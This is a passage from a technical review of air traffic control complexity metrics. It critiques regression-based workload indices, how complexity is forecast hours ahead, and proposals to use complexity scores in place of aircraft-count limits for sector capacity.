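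The proximity terms in the Cleveland model appear to have this problem. An aircraft with a neighbor within 5 miles will usually also have a predicted horizontal separation under 8 miles. One term would then add 0.446 and the other would subtract 0.406, for a net effect of 0.04. The two weights can be interpreted only together, so neither one alone measures how much work a close neighbor causes.

Kopardekar and colleagues excluded a variable if the others could predict more than 90 percent of its variation, which still allowed a great deal of overlap. The four-center data had the same problem. Kopardekar reported that 23 variables were statistically significant there, but that the team grouped them into 12 broader factors because they were likely to depend on each other.

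It is also unclear what the climbing term measured. In the list of weights, it is the number of climbing aircraft, but Kopardekar and colleagues elsewhere mention the "fraction of climbing and descending aircraft," and Toy describes the same variable as a ratio. If it is the share of the sector's aircraft that are climbing, the weight has a much smaller effect. Adding a climbing aircraft to a sector with ten aircraft, two of them climbing, would raise the share from 20 to 27 percent. This would lower the rating by 0.04, while the extra aircraft would raise it by 0.32. The term would no longer break the condition on adding an aircraft, although the rating would still fall slightly when a level aircraft began to climb.

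Overlap may not fully explain the negative weight. In the Atlanta and Fort Worth replays, Manning and Pfleiderer found a correlation of −0.26 between the ratings and the percentage of aircraft climbing or descending, without holding any other variable fixed. One possible reason is that the percentage can be high when few aircraft are present. For example, it is 75 percent when three of four aircraft are climbing, even though four aircraft require little work.

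Kopardekar and colleagues considered their results consistent with earlier research in which European controllers named a mix of climbing and descending aircraft as a critical source of complexity. The same factor appears in both, but the European controllers said it made traffic harder, while the Cleveland weight on climbing aircraft has the opposite sign.

A formula with odd weights can still predict ratings well if new traffic resembles the old, because the overlapping terms will stay correlated. It is much less reliable for explaining what makes traffic difficult. Both rating studies proposed trying neural networks next, but a more flexible method would not remove the overlap among the inputs.

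### Data entries as the yardstick

Manning and Pfleiderer, of the FAA's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute, expected the aircraft count to outperform complexity indices if the measure were taskload rather than a workload rating. They wanted a cheaper way to set staffing levels, which the FAA based on observers timing controllers at work. If routinely recorded data could predict how much controllers did, the agency could update its staffing standards more often.

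They divided the replayed traffic from Atlanta and Fort Worth into six-minute samples and used the 164 that had complete communication records. They measured taskload by counting the commands that the radar controller and radar associate entered into the computer. They compared three predictors: the number of aircraft the sector handled, the average complexity rating from the replays, and a composite of traffic measures that earlier researchers had linked to complexity.

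The composite included radio time, aircraft within 10 miles of each other, the percentage of aircraft climbing or descending, differences in aircraft type, bad weather, active military or other restricted airspace, and two measures of coordination. Because these measures have different units, Manning and Pfleiderer expressed each as the number of standard deviations above or below its average, then added them with equal weights.

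| Predictor of data entries | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft count | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Replay rating | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Count and rating together | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The aircraft count tracked data entries far better than the composite, which had almost no relation to them. But the replay rating did slightly better than the count, and using both was better than using either. Manning and Pfleiderer accepted that the aircraft count alone was not enough.

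The composite's failure does not show that dynamic density fails, because the composite had no terms for turns or predicted conflicts and its equal weights let its parts cancel out. Radio time and clustered aircraft correlated positively with the replay ratings (0.57 and 0.45), while time spent on messages outside the radio frequency and the percentage of aircraft climbing or descending correlated negatively (−0.39 and −0.26). Together, the negative correlations offset more than half of the positive ones.

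Equal weights had worked much better in the 1998 Denver study by Laudeman and colleagues, where every term was a number of aircraft. Percentages, average differences and yes-or-no indicators do not necessarily grow with traffic, so their sum does not measure how much controllers have to do.

Manning and Pfleiderer also noted that the samples contained mostly easy traffic, which gave complexity little chance to make a difference. They recommended testing complexity measures in simulations with heavier traffic than normal. The Cleveland simulation added traffic, but high ratings were still scarce.

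### Actions, replay ratings and live ratings

The same index can look good or bad depending on the yardstick, because each records a different part of a controller's job.

| Yardstick | Used by | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged events | Laudeman and colleagues | Radio exchanges and display adjustments | Planning and watching |
| Data entries | Manning and Pfleiderer | Commands typed into the computer | Radio calls, planning and watching |
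| Replay ratings | Kopardekar and Magyarits | How difficult the traffic looks to an observer | The effort of making decisions |
| Live ratings | Kopardekar and colleagues | How demanding the traffic feels to the person controlling it | Differences in how people use the scale |

Measuring workload by data entries probably favors aircraft counts over complexity indices. Controllers make some entries, such as those for handoffs, for nearly every aircraft, however simple its path. A controller who spends a minute deciding how to separate two converging aircraft may enter one command or none. Data entries are a sensible measure for staffing standards based on observable work, but a poor measure of the mental effort that complexity indices were supposed to capture.

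Replay ratings can reflect planning and watching, which leave no record in the computer. But the observers made no decisions and were not responsible for the result. They also saw traffic that another controller had already managed. If that controller had turned an aircraft early to avoid a conflict, an observer might see only a smooth flow and give it a low rating.

The raters may also have been judging the workload of the controller in the replay rather than complexity, as Manning and Pfleiderer suspected. They pointed out that the four-center study did not define complexity for the raters or ask how they had understood it. A statistical grouping of the variables put the ratings with the aircraft count and data entries, and the complexity composite in a group by itself. Workload would be a reasonable thing for an overload metric to predict, but the ratings would be guesses about another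 person's workload.

Live ratings are the most direct of the four measures because they come from the person doing the work, but it can still be unclear whether they measure complexity or workload. Kopardekar and colleagues collected what they called complexity ratings on devices named Workload Assessment Keypads, and also called them workload ratings. The two can differ, since a controller with an easy solution to difficult traffic could reasonably rate complexity high and workload low.

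Workload ratings also may not reflect the traffic at the moment they are given. Toy tested a future system in which controllers plan flight paths well in advance, with 16 participants who rated their workload every 100 seconds of simulated time. A complexity metric based on planned paths matched their ratings fairly well, but only after a time shift of 800 to 1,100 seconds. Today's controllers do not plan as far ahead, so the gap should be smaller. Still, a regression that pairs each rating with the traffic at that moment will miss work the controller did earlier to prevent a problem.

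Disagreement between raters limits how well any traffic measure can predict their ratings, but averaging the ratings removes much of it. Manning and Pfleiderer averaged ratings across raters and over six minutes, and found a correlation of 0.66 with the aircraft count. This is an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.23 for the count across the individual ratings in the full study. The samples and the method of counting aircraft also differed, so averaging may not account for the whole increase. Still, part of the variance left unexplained by the count in the full study was probably disagreement between raters, which no complexity index could explain either.

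*Selection and evaluation of air traffic complexity metrics* evaluates metrics against facilities' decisions to split or combine sectors. These decisions have practical consequences, but a facility makes far fewer of them than a controller makes radio calls or data entries.

None of these yardsticks measures safety directly. Masalonis and colleagues cited an earlier study that linked controllers' operational errors to sector features other than peak count, and a simulation that suggested errors were more likely after a traffic peak than during it. If that pattern holds in real operations, a metric could match controllers' workload ratings minute by minute and still be lower when errors are more likely.

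## Whether complexity can be forecast early enough to act on

A traffic management coordinator needs to know about complex traffic before it arrives, whereas a controller's rating describes traffic already on the display. The notice needed depends on the response. A supervisor can split a sector or add a controller at fairly short notice, but holding a flight on the ground requires a decision before takeoff. An aircraft cruising at 450 knots covers 900 nautical miles in two hours, so most flights that are due in a sector in two hours and depart from airports within that distance are still at the gate. Masalonis and colleagues therefore tested complexity metrics at look-ahead times of up to 120 minutes.

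### What the forecast has to get right

Small timing errors matter much more when forecasting conflicts than when forecasting aircraft counts, because a conflict forecast requires predicting where two aircraft will be relative to each other, to within a few miles. For a count, it is enough to predict which flights will be inside the sector's boundary.

*Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (Henderson, De Ath and Pepper, 2026) assumes that errors in forecast arrival times near London follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. About two-thirds of flights would then arrive within 5 minutes of the forecast. If a flight takes 12 minutes to cross a sector and is forecast to be halfway through at 3:00, it would have a 77 percent chance of being in the sector at that time, since it would be outside only if it were more than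 6 minutes early or late.

Suppose a second flight at the same altitude crosses the first one's path at right angles, both fly at 450 knots, and both are forecast to reach the crossing at the same moment. They will pass within 5 miles of each other only if they arrive less than 57 seconds apart. If their timing errors are independent, the chance of that is about 11 percent. The chance would still be 8 percent if they were forecast to arrive 5 minutes apart, so the forecast does little to distinguish a collision course from a comfortable gap.

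A forecast of the total number of conflicts can still be useful, because errors for individual pairs of aircraft partly cancel out. Two busy streams that cross will produce more conflicts than two quiet ones, even if nobody can predict which aircraft will be involved.

Software can predict a turn that is part of the filed route, but not one that a controller will order to resolve a conflict. The controller's later decisions also make a good forecast look wrong. If software predicts a conflict for 3:00 and the controller prevents it by turning one of the aircraft at 2:50, a comparison with the traffic at 3:00 would count the prediction as an error, even though preventing the conflict took work.

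Masalonis and colleagues measured how predictable each of 41 metrics was by finding the shortest look-ahead time at which the correlation between forecast and actual values fell below 0.3. This standard is lenient because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. They thought some metrics did better because those metrics used the highest value over an interval instead of the value at one instant. If software forecasts a difficult period for 3:00 and the period begins at 3:04, the forecast counts as an error in a minute-by-minute comparison, though a coordinator would have been right to act on it. Using the highest value over an interval would make an aircraft count easier to forecast too.

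### Twenty minutes ahead at Fort Worth

In *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management*, Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe (1998) tested how well software could forecast NASA's index at the Fort Worth center. They assumed, without testing it, that the index was a good measure of workload. The software, NASA's Center-TRACON Automation System, projected each aircraft's path from its radar track, flight plan and performance, and from the weather forecast.

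In Sector 86, arrivals for Dallas/Fort Worth merge with departures from Houston and flights passing through. Forecasts for the sector made 5 minutes ahead followed the index closely, but those made 20 minutes ahead did not. The center's computer supplied tracks only for aircraft inside the center or within about 50 nautical miles of it. An aircraft at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so the 20-minute forecasts left out some of the aircraft that would be in the sector.

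Sridhar and colleagues added national traffic data for aircraft up to 250 miles outside the center, then compared the 20-minute forecasts for ten sectors. The table shows their results averaged by sector type.

| Sectors | Mean error, center data only | Mean error, outside data added |
|---|---|---|
| Four arrival sectors | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Five departure sectors | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Sector 86 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
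| All ten | 9.9 | 7.2 |

The errors are the actual index minus the forecast, in index points. The mean error was positive in every sector, so the forecasts were too low on average, as one would expect if aircraft were missing. But the mean understates the typical error, because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. The standard deviation fell only from 10.2 to 9.5. Combining it with the mean gives a root-mean-square error of 14.2 points before the change and 11.9 after. The extra data removed much of the bias in the arrival sectors and in Sector 86, but left most of the scatter.

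In the worst departure sector, the mean error fell only from 25.4 to 23.9. If the forecasts used the controllers' own weights, as an earlier check at Denver had, an error of 23.9 is half the score of the mixed sector in the worked example (47.79). The software did not project a flight's path until it received the first radar track, so it left out aircraft that had not yet taken off. Data from farther away could not help, because these aircraft were on the ground nearby. Sridhar and colleagues reported that NASA was changing the software to include departures. The forecast positions of those flights would then depend on uncertain takeoff times. At a look-ahead time of two hours, the same problem would affect many more flights.

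The index also differed slightly from the one Laudeman and colleagues had tested. Its conflict terms counted nearby aircraft instead of predicted conflicts, as in the later four-center study, but Sridhar and colleagues kept the original weights. With the controllers' weights, two aircraft flying side by side 20 miles apart would each add the 4.00 meant for a conflict within 25 miles.

This change probably made the index easier to forecast. To predict a conflict term 20 minutes ahead under the original definition, software would have to estimate where the aircraft will be and then project their paths up to 20 minutes further. Under the new definition it needs only the positions, and an error of a few miles often leaves a pair in the same distance band. The 1998 index may therefore be harder to forecast than the Fort Worth errors suggest.

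Sridhar and colleagues also charted forecasts of the aircraft count in Sector 86, and the outside data improved these too. But they gave error statistics only for the index, so the statistics do not show how much harder the index was to forecast than the count.

### Two hours ahead at four centers

Kopardekar and Magyarits used their replay ratings from four centers to test much longer forecasts. For each rated moment, software calculated the complexity variables from forecasts made up to 120 minutes earlier. They first put these forecast values into the equation they had fitted to actual traffic, but it did worse than an equation based on the predicted aircraft count. Some of its estimates were far outside the seven-point rating scale, and the highest was 16.9.

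They then fitted a new equation to the forecast values and included the look-ahead time as one of the variables.

| Equation | R, actual traffic | R, forecast traffic | R², forecast traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft count | 0.479 | 0.411 | 0.17 |
| Combined index | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.40 |

When Kopardekar and Magyarits used forecasts, the count's fit to the ratings got worse, as expected, but the index's fit did not. This is surprising because a forecast cannot normally contain more information about the traffic than the traffic itself. One reason may be that the index had another variable and newly fitted weights. Another may be that the variables that give each sector its own baseline, such as the sector's volume, need no forecasting.

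On the replays held back for testing, the new equation had an average error of about one rating point, smaller than that of either the count equation or the original index. The error changed little with look-ahead time, which Kopardekar and Magyarits took as evidence that dynamic density can be predicted up to two hours ahead.

A forecast can be poor even if its error stays steady as the lead time grows. Suppose four periods have ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A forecaster who ignores the traffic and always predicts the mean, 3.5, will be off by one point on average. The error will be the same 10 minutes ahead and two hours ahead because the prediction never changes, and the forecast will give no warning of the period rated 5.

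Regression pushes predictions toward the average in this way when its inputs are unreliable. The equation for the predicted count was

rating = 2.481 + 0.110 × predicted aircraft

With actual counts, each aircraft had added 0.165 points to the estimated rating, so an increase from 8 aircraft to 16 raised it by 1.3 points. With forecast counts, the same increase raised it by only 0.9. The new index equation's predictions were also less extreme than the actual ratings. On the held-back replays, they never exceeded 5.2, although the average ratings reached 6.2.

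Adding a term for look-ahead time to the equation does not solve this. The term moves every prediction made at a given look-ahead time up or down by the same amount, so it can correct forecasts that are consistently too low, like those at Fort Worth. But the equation still gives a predicted conflict the same weight two hours ahead as 10 minutes ahead, even though the 10-minute prediction is far more reliable. The fitted weight is a compromise between short and long look-ahead times. Separate equations for each would allow predicted conflicts to have less weight at long look-ahead times, when they are less certain.

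Kopardekar and Magyarits also pointed out that the raw predicted count varied considerably with look-ahead time, while the index was stable. That comparison favors the index, because regression had already smoothed its values. When they converted the count to a rating in the same way, it was fairly stable too.

### Forecasts that include uncertainty

The four-center study used a single predicted path for each aircraft. In *Bayesian Network Modelling of ATC Complexity Metrics*, Gomez Comendador, Arnaldo Valdés and colleagues argued that existing metrics do not properly account for how uncertain paths affect complexity forecasts. More recent methods estimate the probabilities of different traffic situations.

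Henderson and colleagues developed a forecast for London Middle Sector, which lies above some of Europe's busiest airports and where most aircraft are climbing or descending. They forecast the number of relevant pairs, meaning pairs of aircraft that a controller must separate or at least watch. They identified these pairs with a filter designed for Brussels, which they adapted using feedback from two licensed controllers. In a final set of 50 traffic samples, the controllers agreed with 84 percent of the pairs the adapted filter selected, and the filter found 84 percent of the pairs the controllers considered relevant.

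The forecast divides the sector's routes into legs of 5 to 10 nautical miles. From each flight's predicted arrival times and the 5-minute standard deviation, software calculates the chance that the flight will be on each leg at a given moment. It then uses traffic from 2024 to find how often aircraft on any two legs formed a relevant pair. For each pair of legs, the expected number is

chance of an aircraft on leg 1 × chance of an aircraft on leg 2 × past share of such pairs that were relevant

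If the two chances are 0.2 and 0.3, and 60 percent of past pairs on those legs were relevant, the result is 0.036. Adding the results for all pairs of legs gives the sector forecast.

This method uses the past record of where traffic flows interact, so it does not need to predict which two aircraft will meet. Controllers work in a similar way when they watch the points where familiar flows merge or cross. The past shares also reflect some of what controllers usually do, since they come from traffic that controllers had already managed. But the software assigns zero to any two legs that never had aircraft on them at the same time in the past data. If a storm pushes flights onto unusual routes, the forecast could miss the new interactions. Multiplying the chances also treats the two flights' delays as independent, although a strong headwind may delay both.

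Henderson and colleagues tested the forecast every minute between 06:00 and 16:00 on one day in May 2025. They used rank correlation to measure how well the forecast ordered moments by their number of relevant pairs. The correlation was 0.68 at both 30 and 45 minutes ahead, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for a forecast of the aircraft count. At 45 minutes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.06 to 0.21.

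A steady correlation requires the forecast to rise and fall with the outcome, so it cannot come from always predicting the average, as a steady average error can. It could partly come from the daily traffic pattern, such as the busy hour after noon. The comparison also favors the new method because the filter supplied the "actual" number of relevant pairs, which a forecast of relevant pairs should predict better than a forecast of aircraft does. Testing whether the new method also predicts workload better would require ratings from controllers.

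The London forecast is for supervisors who decide when to split sectors and how to assign controllers, and 45 minutes' notice may be enough for that. Its flight data arrive no more than an hour before an aircraft reaches the sector, so supporting decisions two hours ahead would require another data source.

Samardžić, Andraši and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Air Traffic Complexity Analysis Considering Prediction Uncertainties in Traffic Scenarios*, forecast complexity up to eight hours ahead in Austrian airspace on a day of severe thunderstorms in June 2018. Their software generated many possible paths for each flight. For the longer forecasts, it combined 20 versions of the weather with up to 10 takeoff times, for up to 200 paths per flight. It then built hundreds of traffic scenarios, each with one path per flight and the same version of the weather for all flights, and calculated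 the complexity of each scenario. The resulting range of values shows a traffic manager how uncertain the forecast is.

They also used a measure that tolerates timing errors. It divides the airspace into boxes 20 miles wide and 3,000 feet high, and treats aircraft in the same box during the same 20 minutes as potentially interacting. A flight that is a few minutes late will often still share a box with the same aircraft. However, the measure also counts many pairs that never come close enough to need a controller's attention.

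Samardžić and colleagues' average forecast differed from simulator values by 12 to 23 percent, with larger errors in sectors where complexity was lower. This is encouraging because the difficult sectors matter most. But they used planned flights and a simulator instead of radar records of actual flights, so their errors may leave out much of the difference between planned and actual traffic.

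## Whether a complexity score can serve as a limit

A complexity score can track workload well, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which to stop sending traffic. How much that threshold matters depends on how traffic managers use the score. If it were a hard limit, they would hold flights back whenever the forecast score passed the threshold. If it were a second check, it would help coordinators decide which aircraft-count alerts need action. It could also help a coordinator who has already decided to act choose which flight to move.

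### The search for a maximum manageable complexity

In late 2006 and early 2007, NASA and FAA researchers had twelve controllers from busy en route centers work simulated traffic in a fictional sector. They wanted to find the highest complexity a controller could handle, and in 2008 they described this as the first formal attempt to base a sector's capacity on such a value.

Each run started with 5 aircraft, and the traffic rose toward 50 over 50 minutes. The controllers were to stop the run when they reached the most workload they could manage. Every two minutes they rated their workload from 1 to 10. Ratings of 3 to 5 meant moderate work with a low but growing chance of error, 6 to 8 meant some chance of error, and 9 or 10 meant that they would probably have to leave tasks unfinished.

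The researchers fitted a complexity score to these ratings, starting from the same 52 variables as in the Cleveland simulation. The score had an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for an equation based on the aircraft count. Both equations also accounted for the number of controllers on the team and whether they gave instructions by voice or data link. The score's lead of 0.09 was less than half its lead at Cleveland. There was only one sector, so the score could not gain from giving each sector its own baseline. The aircraft count also varied far more than it does in normal traffic, which would have helped the count predict the ratings. The researchers reported no test on ratings held back from the fitting, so the lead might be even smaller on new traffic.

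The score predicts a workload rating, so it uses the same scale of 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers assumed a MAP of 21, the top of the range that the FAA allowed for a sector that takes 12 minutes to cross.

| Complexity score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | No loss of separation, with up to about 24 aircraft |
| 4 | Two losses of separation |
| 5 and above | All other losses of separation |
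| About 5 | Matched the MAP of 21 aircraft |
| Just over 5 to just under 9 | Average score when controllers stopped, depending on how long they had worked |

Most controllers stopped with more than 21 aircraft. The researchers concluded that limits based on complexity would vary and would usually be higher than the MAP. But controllers lost separation at scores below those at which they typically stopped. The stopping point therefore shows how much traffic they were willing to attempt, which was more than they could reliably keep apart.

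A score limit just below 4, where no losses of separation occurred, would usually have been stricter than the MAP of 21 aircraft. That MAP matched a score of about 5, so typical traffic would have reached a score of 4 with fewer than 21 aircraft. The published analysis gives 24 aircraft as both an average and a maximum, but only the maximum fits easily with that match. If 24 is the maximum, a score limit would allow an occasional easy group of 24 aircraft but hold back many ordinary groups of 20.

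### Why the experiment could not fix a safe value

The number of aircraft, the complexity score and the time on the job rose together in every run, so a controller who lost separation at a score of 6 also had more aircraft and had been working longer than at a score of 3. More aircraft also create more chances for an error, because 12 aircraft make 66 possible pairs and 24 make 276. The researchers sorted the losses of separation by score but did not publish the same breakdown by count, so a count limit might have distinguished safe traffic from unsafe traffic just as well. They also didn't adjust for how long controllers spent at each score.

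Traffic grew by nearly one aircraft a minute, so no controller worked for long at a steady level. The researchers thought that scores below 4 probably corresponded to traffic that controllers could sustain, but the study's design could not test this.

Controllers also stopped at different points. Four runs ended after a workload rating of only 2, 3 or 4, perhaps because the controller expected the workload to rise and stopped early, while others continued to 9 or 10. A hard limit low enough for the cautious controllers would delay flights the others could handle, and a higher limit would overload some controllers.

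The invented sector and new equipment may have made errors more likely. The experiment compared three workstations, one of them a prototype, and assumed that 70 to 75 percent of aircraft had equipment expected for 2015. The researchers cautioned that unfamiliar displays, procedures, automation and separation standards could explain some of the losses of separation. A limit of 4 based on this simulation may therefore be too strict for a controller in a familiar sector.

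One result does favor a score over a count. At a given number of aircraft, complexity scores were lower when controllers could send instructions by data link. A limit on the score would therefore allow more aircraft as equipment improved, without anyone having to raise it by hand as they would a limit on the count.

The score's weights cause more trouble when it is used as a limit than when it is used for prediction. The published weight on the number of aircraft within 10 miles of the sector boundary is −0.95, so moving an aircraft toward the edge would lower the score. The term may be a share of the aircraft instead of a count, like the doubtful climbing term in the Cleveland model, but the weight would still be negative. Such a term can help the score match the ratings as long as nobody acts on the score. But if traffic managers had to keep the score below 4, they could do so by changing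 the traffic in ways that don't reduce the controller's work.

### Seven terms instead of dozens

In 2009, Klein, Rodgers and Leiden proposed simplified dynamic density, a short index whose inputs were already available in the FAA's national traffic data. Software calculates its seven terms from the traffic in a 15-minute period. Lai and Zelinski list these weights:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | 2.2 |
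| Aircraft close to each other | 1.2 |
| Transfers across the sector boundary | 0.4 |
| Altitude changes | 0.2 |
| Variance of headings | 0.0005 |
| Variance of speeds | 0.0005 |
| Aircraft per unit of volume | 30,000 |

The index has no term for predicted conflicts, and it depends much more on the number of aircraft than the Denver formula does. One more aircraft adds as much to the score as 11 altitude changes, whereas in the Denver formula one altitude change counted slightly more than one aircraft. The term for headings makes little difference. If headings are in degrees, two equal streams crossing at right angles have a variance of 45², or 2,025, which adds about one point when multiplied by 0.0005. That is less than half the weight of one aircraft. Crossing streams would score noticeably higher than an orderly line only if they also brought aircraft close together.

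The weights came from simulations with controllers in a generic airspace. Lai and Zelinski applied them to high-altitude sectors in all 20 continental centers, but acknowledged that the right weights might differ between centers. They treated any score above 70 as unsafe. A score of 70 matched peak traffic on a good-weather day, so it describes a busy period more than a point where controllers began to make errors.

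### From scores back to aircraft counts

Lai and Zelinski used the score to calculate an aircraft count limit for each sector, and their simulator enforced that limit rather than one on the score itself. In the simpler of their two methods, the software divided a day's traffic into 15-minute periods, discarded those that scored above 70, and used the highest peak count among the rest as the sector's limit for the whole day. No limit could be lower than 5, and a sector that scored above 70 all day kept its published MAP.

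Here is an invented example.

| Period | Score | Peak count |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 62 | 12 |
| 10:00 | 69 | 13 |
| 17:00 | 85 | 17 |
| 18:00 | 74 | 12 |

Only the 9:00 and 10:00 periods score 70 or less, so the limit is 13. But the 18:00 traffic scores above 70 with 12 aircraft, so the limit allows traffic that is too complex by the score. Turning the score into a fixed count loses the information about the traffic mix, which was the reason for using a score. It also bases the limit on the easiest busy period of the day.

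The other method recalculated the limit every 15 minutes from a forecast of the next six hours. If the forecast score was 70 or less, the sector kept its published MAP. Otherwise, the software removed the flights that added most to the score, one at a time, until the score fell to 70. If the peak count of the remaining flights was higher than the published MAP, that count became the new limit. As Lai and Zelinski describe it, this rule could never lower a sector's limit, and could raise it only when the forecast traffic was too complex.

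They simulated 46,811 flights from April 21, 2005, a busy day with good weather, and compared both methods with the published MAP values and with the old flight-time formula. They ran each version twice, once with unlimited airport capacity and once with actual capacity. The table gives the average delay, in minutes, of late flights.

| Source of the sector limits | Unlimited airports | Actual airport capacity |
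|---|---|---|
| Published MAP values | 2.59 | 7.48 |
| Flight-time formula, fixed | 4.15 | 8.98 |
| Flight-time formula, recalculated | 2.71 | 7.42 |
| Simplified dynamic density, fixed | 0.36 | 6.38 |
| Simplified dynamic density, recalculated | 0.74 | 6.83 |

With unlimited airport capacity, fixed limits based on the score cut the average delay by 86 percent compared with the published values. With actual airport capacity, they cut it by 15 percent, or about a minute per delayed flight, because many flights had to wait for a runway regardless of sector capacity. In that case, the average delay fell in 13 of the 20 centers and rose in the other seven.

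Less delay is a benefit only if controllers can handle the extra traffic, and the simulation had no controllers. Lai and Zelinski reported delays, aircraft counts and capacities, but no workload ratings or losses of separation. Much higher limits in every sector would have reduced delay even more, whether or not controllers could have handled the traffic.

Lai and Zelinski also used the same day's traffic to set the limits and to compare delays. In a sector that never scored above 70, the fixed method set the limit at the highest count in that traffic. They reported that peak demand averaged 1.03 times the limit under this method and 0.83 times the published MAP, and treated the value closer to 1 as a sign of better limits. But a limit set at the observed peak will match that peak even if the sector could have handled much more traffic. Testing the limits on another day's traffic would have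 been more informative.

The published MAP values were generally higher than the score-based limits, so the delay savings must have come mainly from a minority of sectors where the score allowed more aircraft. The Miami center gained most, with average delay down by 6.6 minutes at actual airport capacity. Hanson and colleagues later found MAP values there that differed sharply from the formula, and inferred that local staff had adjusted them for complexity. If staff had set low values in 2005 for reasons that the seven terms omit, raising those values would save time by removing a protection.

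### A score on the same scale as the count

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a score as a working limit in simulations with controllers and traffic managers. In *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)*, Prevot and Lee designed the score to express how many aircraft the traffic would feel like to a controller. Eighteen aircraft in a sector with a storm might have a score of 22 because they take as much work as 22 aircraft on an ordinary day. Traffic managers can then compare the score with a MAP value, as they do with the aircraft count.

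The calculation starts from normal conditions for the sector, in which the count predicts workload well. Each adjustment equals 1 under those conditions, and the score is

score = aircraft × primary adjustments + normal number of aircraft × sum of [weight × (secondary adjustment − 1)]

If every adjustment is 1, the score equals the aircraft count. Primary adjustments, for weather and sector size, multiply the count. The weather adjustment doubles the count if the number of aircraft heading into bad weather is half the MAP. The size adjustment multiplies the count by about 1.11 if the sector has half the normal volume. Secondary adjustments, for climbing and descending aircraft, predicted conflicts and aircraft without a data link, add or subtract a smaller amount that does not depend on the current count.

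Prevot and Lee chose the factors and normal values with the help of experienced air traffic staff, instead of fitting dozens of weights by regression. This makes the score easier to understand and adapt to new equipment, but its accuracy depends on whether the experts correctly judged how much work each factor causes.

Lee and Prevot's *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments* reported a test in simulated Kansas City airspace. Two traffic management coordinators and two supervisors rerouted flights whenever the forecast complexity score exceeded 24. The researchers varied the share of aircraft with a data link, and controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6.

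| Aircraft with a data link | Average count | Average score | Average workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 17 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 | 2.6 |

Across a few such averages, workload had a correlation of 0.97 with the score and −0.91 with the count. The planners were using the score as their limit, so they removed more flights when few aircraft had a data link and let more through when most did. This made the count highest when each aircraft took the least work, so the negative correlation does not mean that extra aircraft made the work easier.

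The table is good evidence that a count limit would have suited this mixed fleet poorly. But average workload fell by 1.4 points on a six-point scale while the average score fell by only 2 aircraft, so the same limit of 24 allowed much harder work in one condition than in another. Lee and Prevot accepted that their score should have given more weight to the difference between aircraft with and without a data link.

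In July 2011 the Ames team tested the score in Cleveland's highest airspace, where in some runs part of the traffic flew along reserved one-way corridors. Traffic managers had to keep each sector's score at or below 25, and supervisors then worked to bring it to 22. In the runs without corridors, the planned traffic would have reached 30 aircraft. The planners moved enough flights to keep the controllers busy but not overloaded, so a score can work as a limit in practice. An aircraft count would probably have worked nearly as well in those runs, because the score and the count were close.

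The score underestimated workload when aircraft with a data link used the corridors. Prevot and Lee had assumed that controllers could practically ignore these aircraft, and the formula removed nearly all of them from the total. In one sector with two corridors, the score fell far below the level that matched the controllers' workload. Controllers could ignore only about half of the corridor aircraft, because the others had to leave their corridor inside the sector or had traffic trying to cross it.

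Workload stayed manageable, so the mistake did no harm in the simulation. In real operations, a hard limit based on the same formula could have admitted too much traffic without any alert. Prevot and Lee later changed the adjustment and matched the ratings much better, but they used data from the same runs.

### Checking whether an alert is real

If the score were used as a second check, the aircraft count would still raise the alert, and the score would help the coordinator decide how to respond. In a 2003 study for MITRE, Masalonis and colleagues looked for measures suited to this kind of decision. They wanted only a few, so that staff could learn what each one meant and software could calculate them quickly.

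They judged each of the 41 candidates by how well it predicted the controllers' ratings on its own, how far ahead software could forecast it, whether it met their four conditions for a sensible metric, and whether it repeated information in another measure. They also used a statistical test that penalizes extra terms. A new term with one weight passed only if it made the observed ratings at least 2.7 times as probable.

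Masalonis and colleagues kept 12 measures, eight of them from Wyndemere's index. They thought these eight did well partly because Wyndemere had adjusted them to a common scale. The other four were the aircraft count, the sector's volume, its MAP, and the number of speed changes, which came from the index of Laudeman and colleagues.

Because fitting the model separately to each center had improved it so little, they suggested handling local differences through rules for using the measures. Prevot and Lee, like Toy, considered regression weights valid only for the sectors used to fit them. Weights that fit a sector imperfectly matter less for a rough check than for a hard limit, where a small error could put the sector on the wrong side of the threshold.

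Masalonis and colleagues also interviewed eight traffic management coordinators, five from the Kansas City center and three from Indianapolis. The coordinators rated how important 16 factors were to their decisions, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). They were told to ignore how hard each factor would be to forecast.

| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predicted peak count | 4.63 |
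| Sector capacity lost to severe storms | 4.63 |
| Weather at busy destination airports | 4.63 |
| Traffic at the same altitude on merging or crossing flows | 4.50 |
| Wave of departures near the sector | 4.25 |
| Traffic at the same altitude, close together | 3.88 |
| Time above the MAP | 3.75 |
| Merge or crossing at a narrow angle | 2.43 |
| Traffic off its usual routes | 2.25 |

With eight people, the difference between 4.63 and 4.50 is one extra point from one person, so the coordinators valued crossing traffic about as highly as the peak count. They rated traffic off its usual routes low, although the MIT researchers considered familiar routes central to the controller's work. The low rating does not settle whether familiar routes matter to controllers, because the coordinators were judging what would affect their own decisions, and they do not separate aircraft themselves.

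The researchers then showed the coordinators a chart with four colored bars, one for each part of the predicted workload. Some would have preferred a single number. They were used to working with the peak count, and thought that too many factors would slow and distract them. Others thought they could use the bars to judge whether an alerted sector was "really red", meaning that it needed action. They might need several measures to reduce the flow if all the bars were high, but none if only one was.

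A single score would combine the bars and hide this difference. Two sectors could both score 25, one because of moderate crowding, climbing and crossing traffic, the other because many aircraft are converging at one altitude. The bars would show the coordinator which problem to solve. But the suggestion that one high bar needs no action could be dangerous in the second sector, where converging traffic alone might overload the controller. Each bar's threshold would need as much testing as the threshold for a single score.

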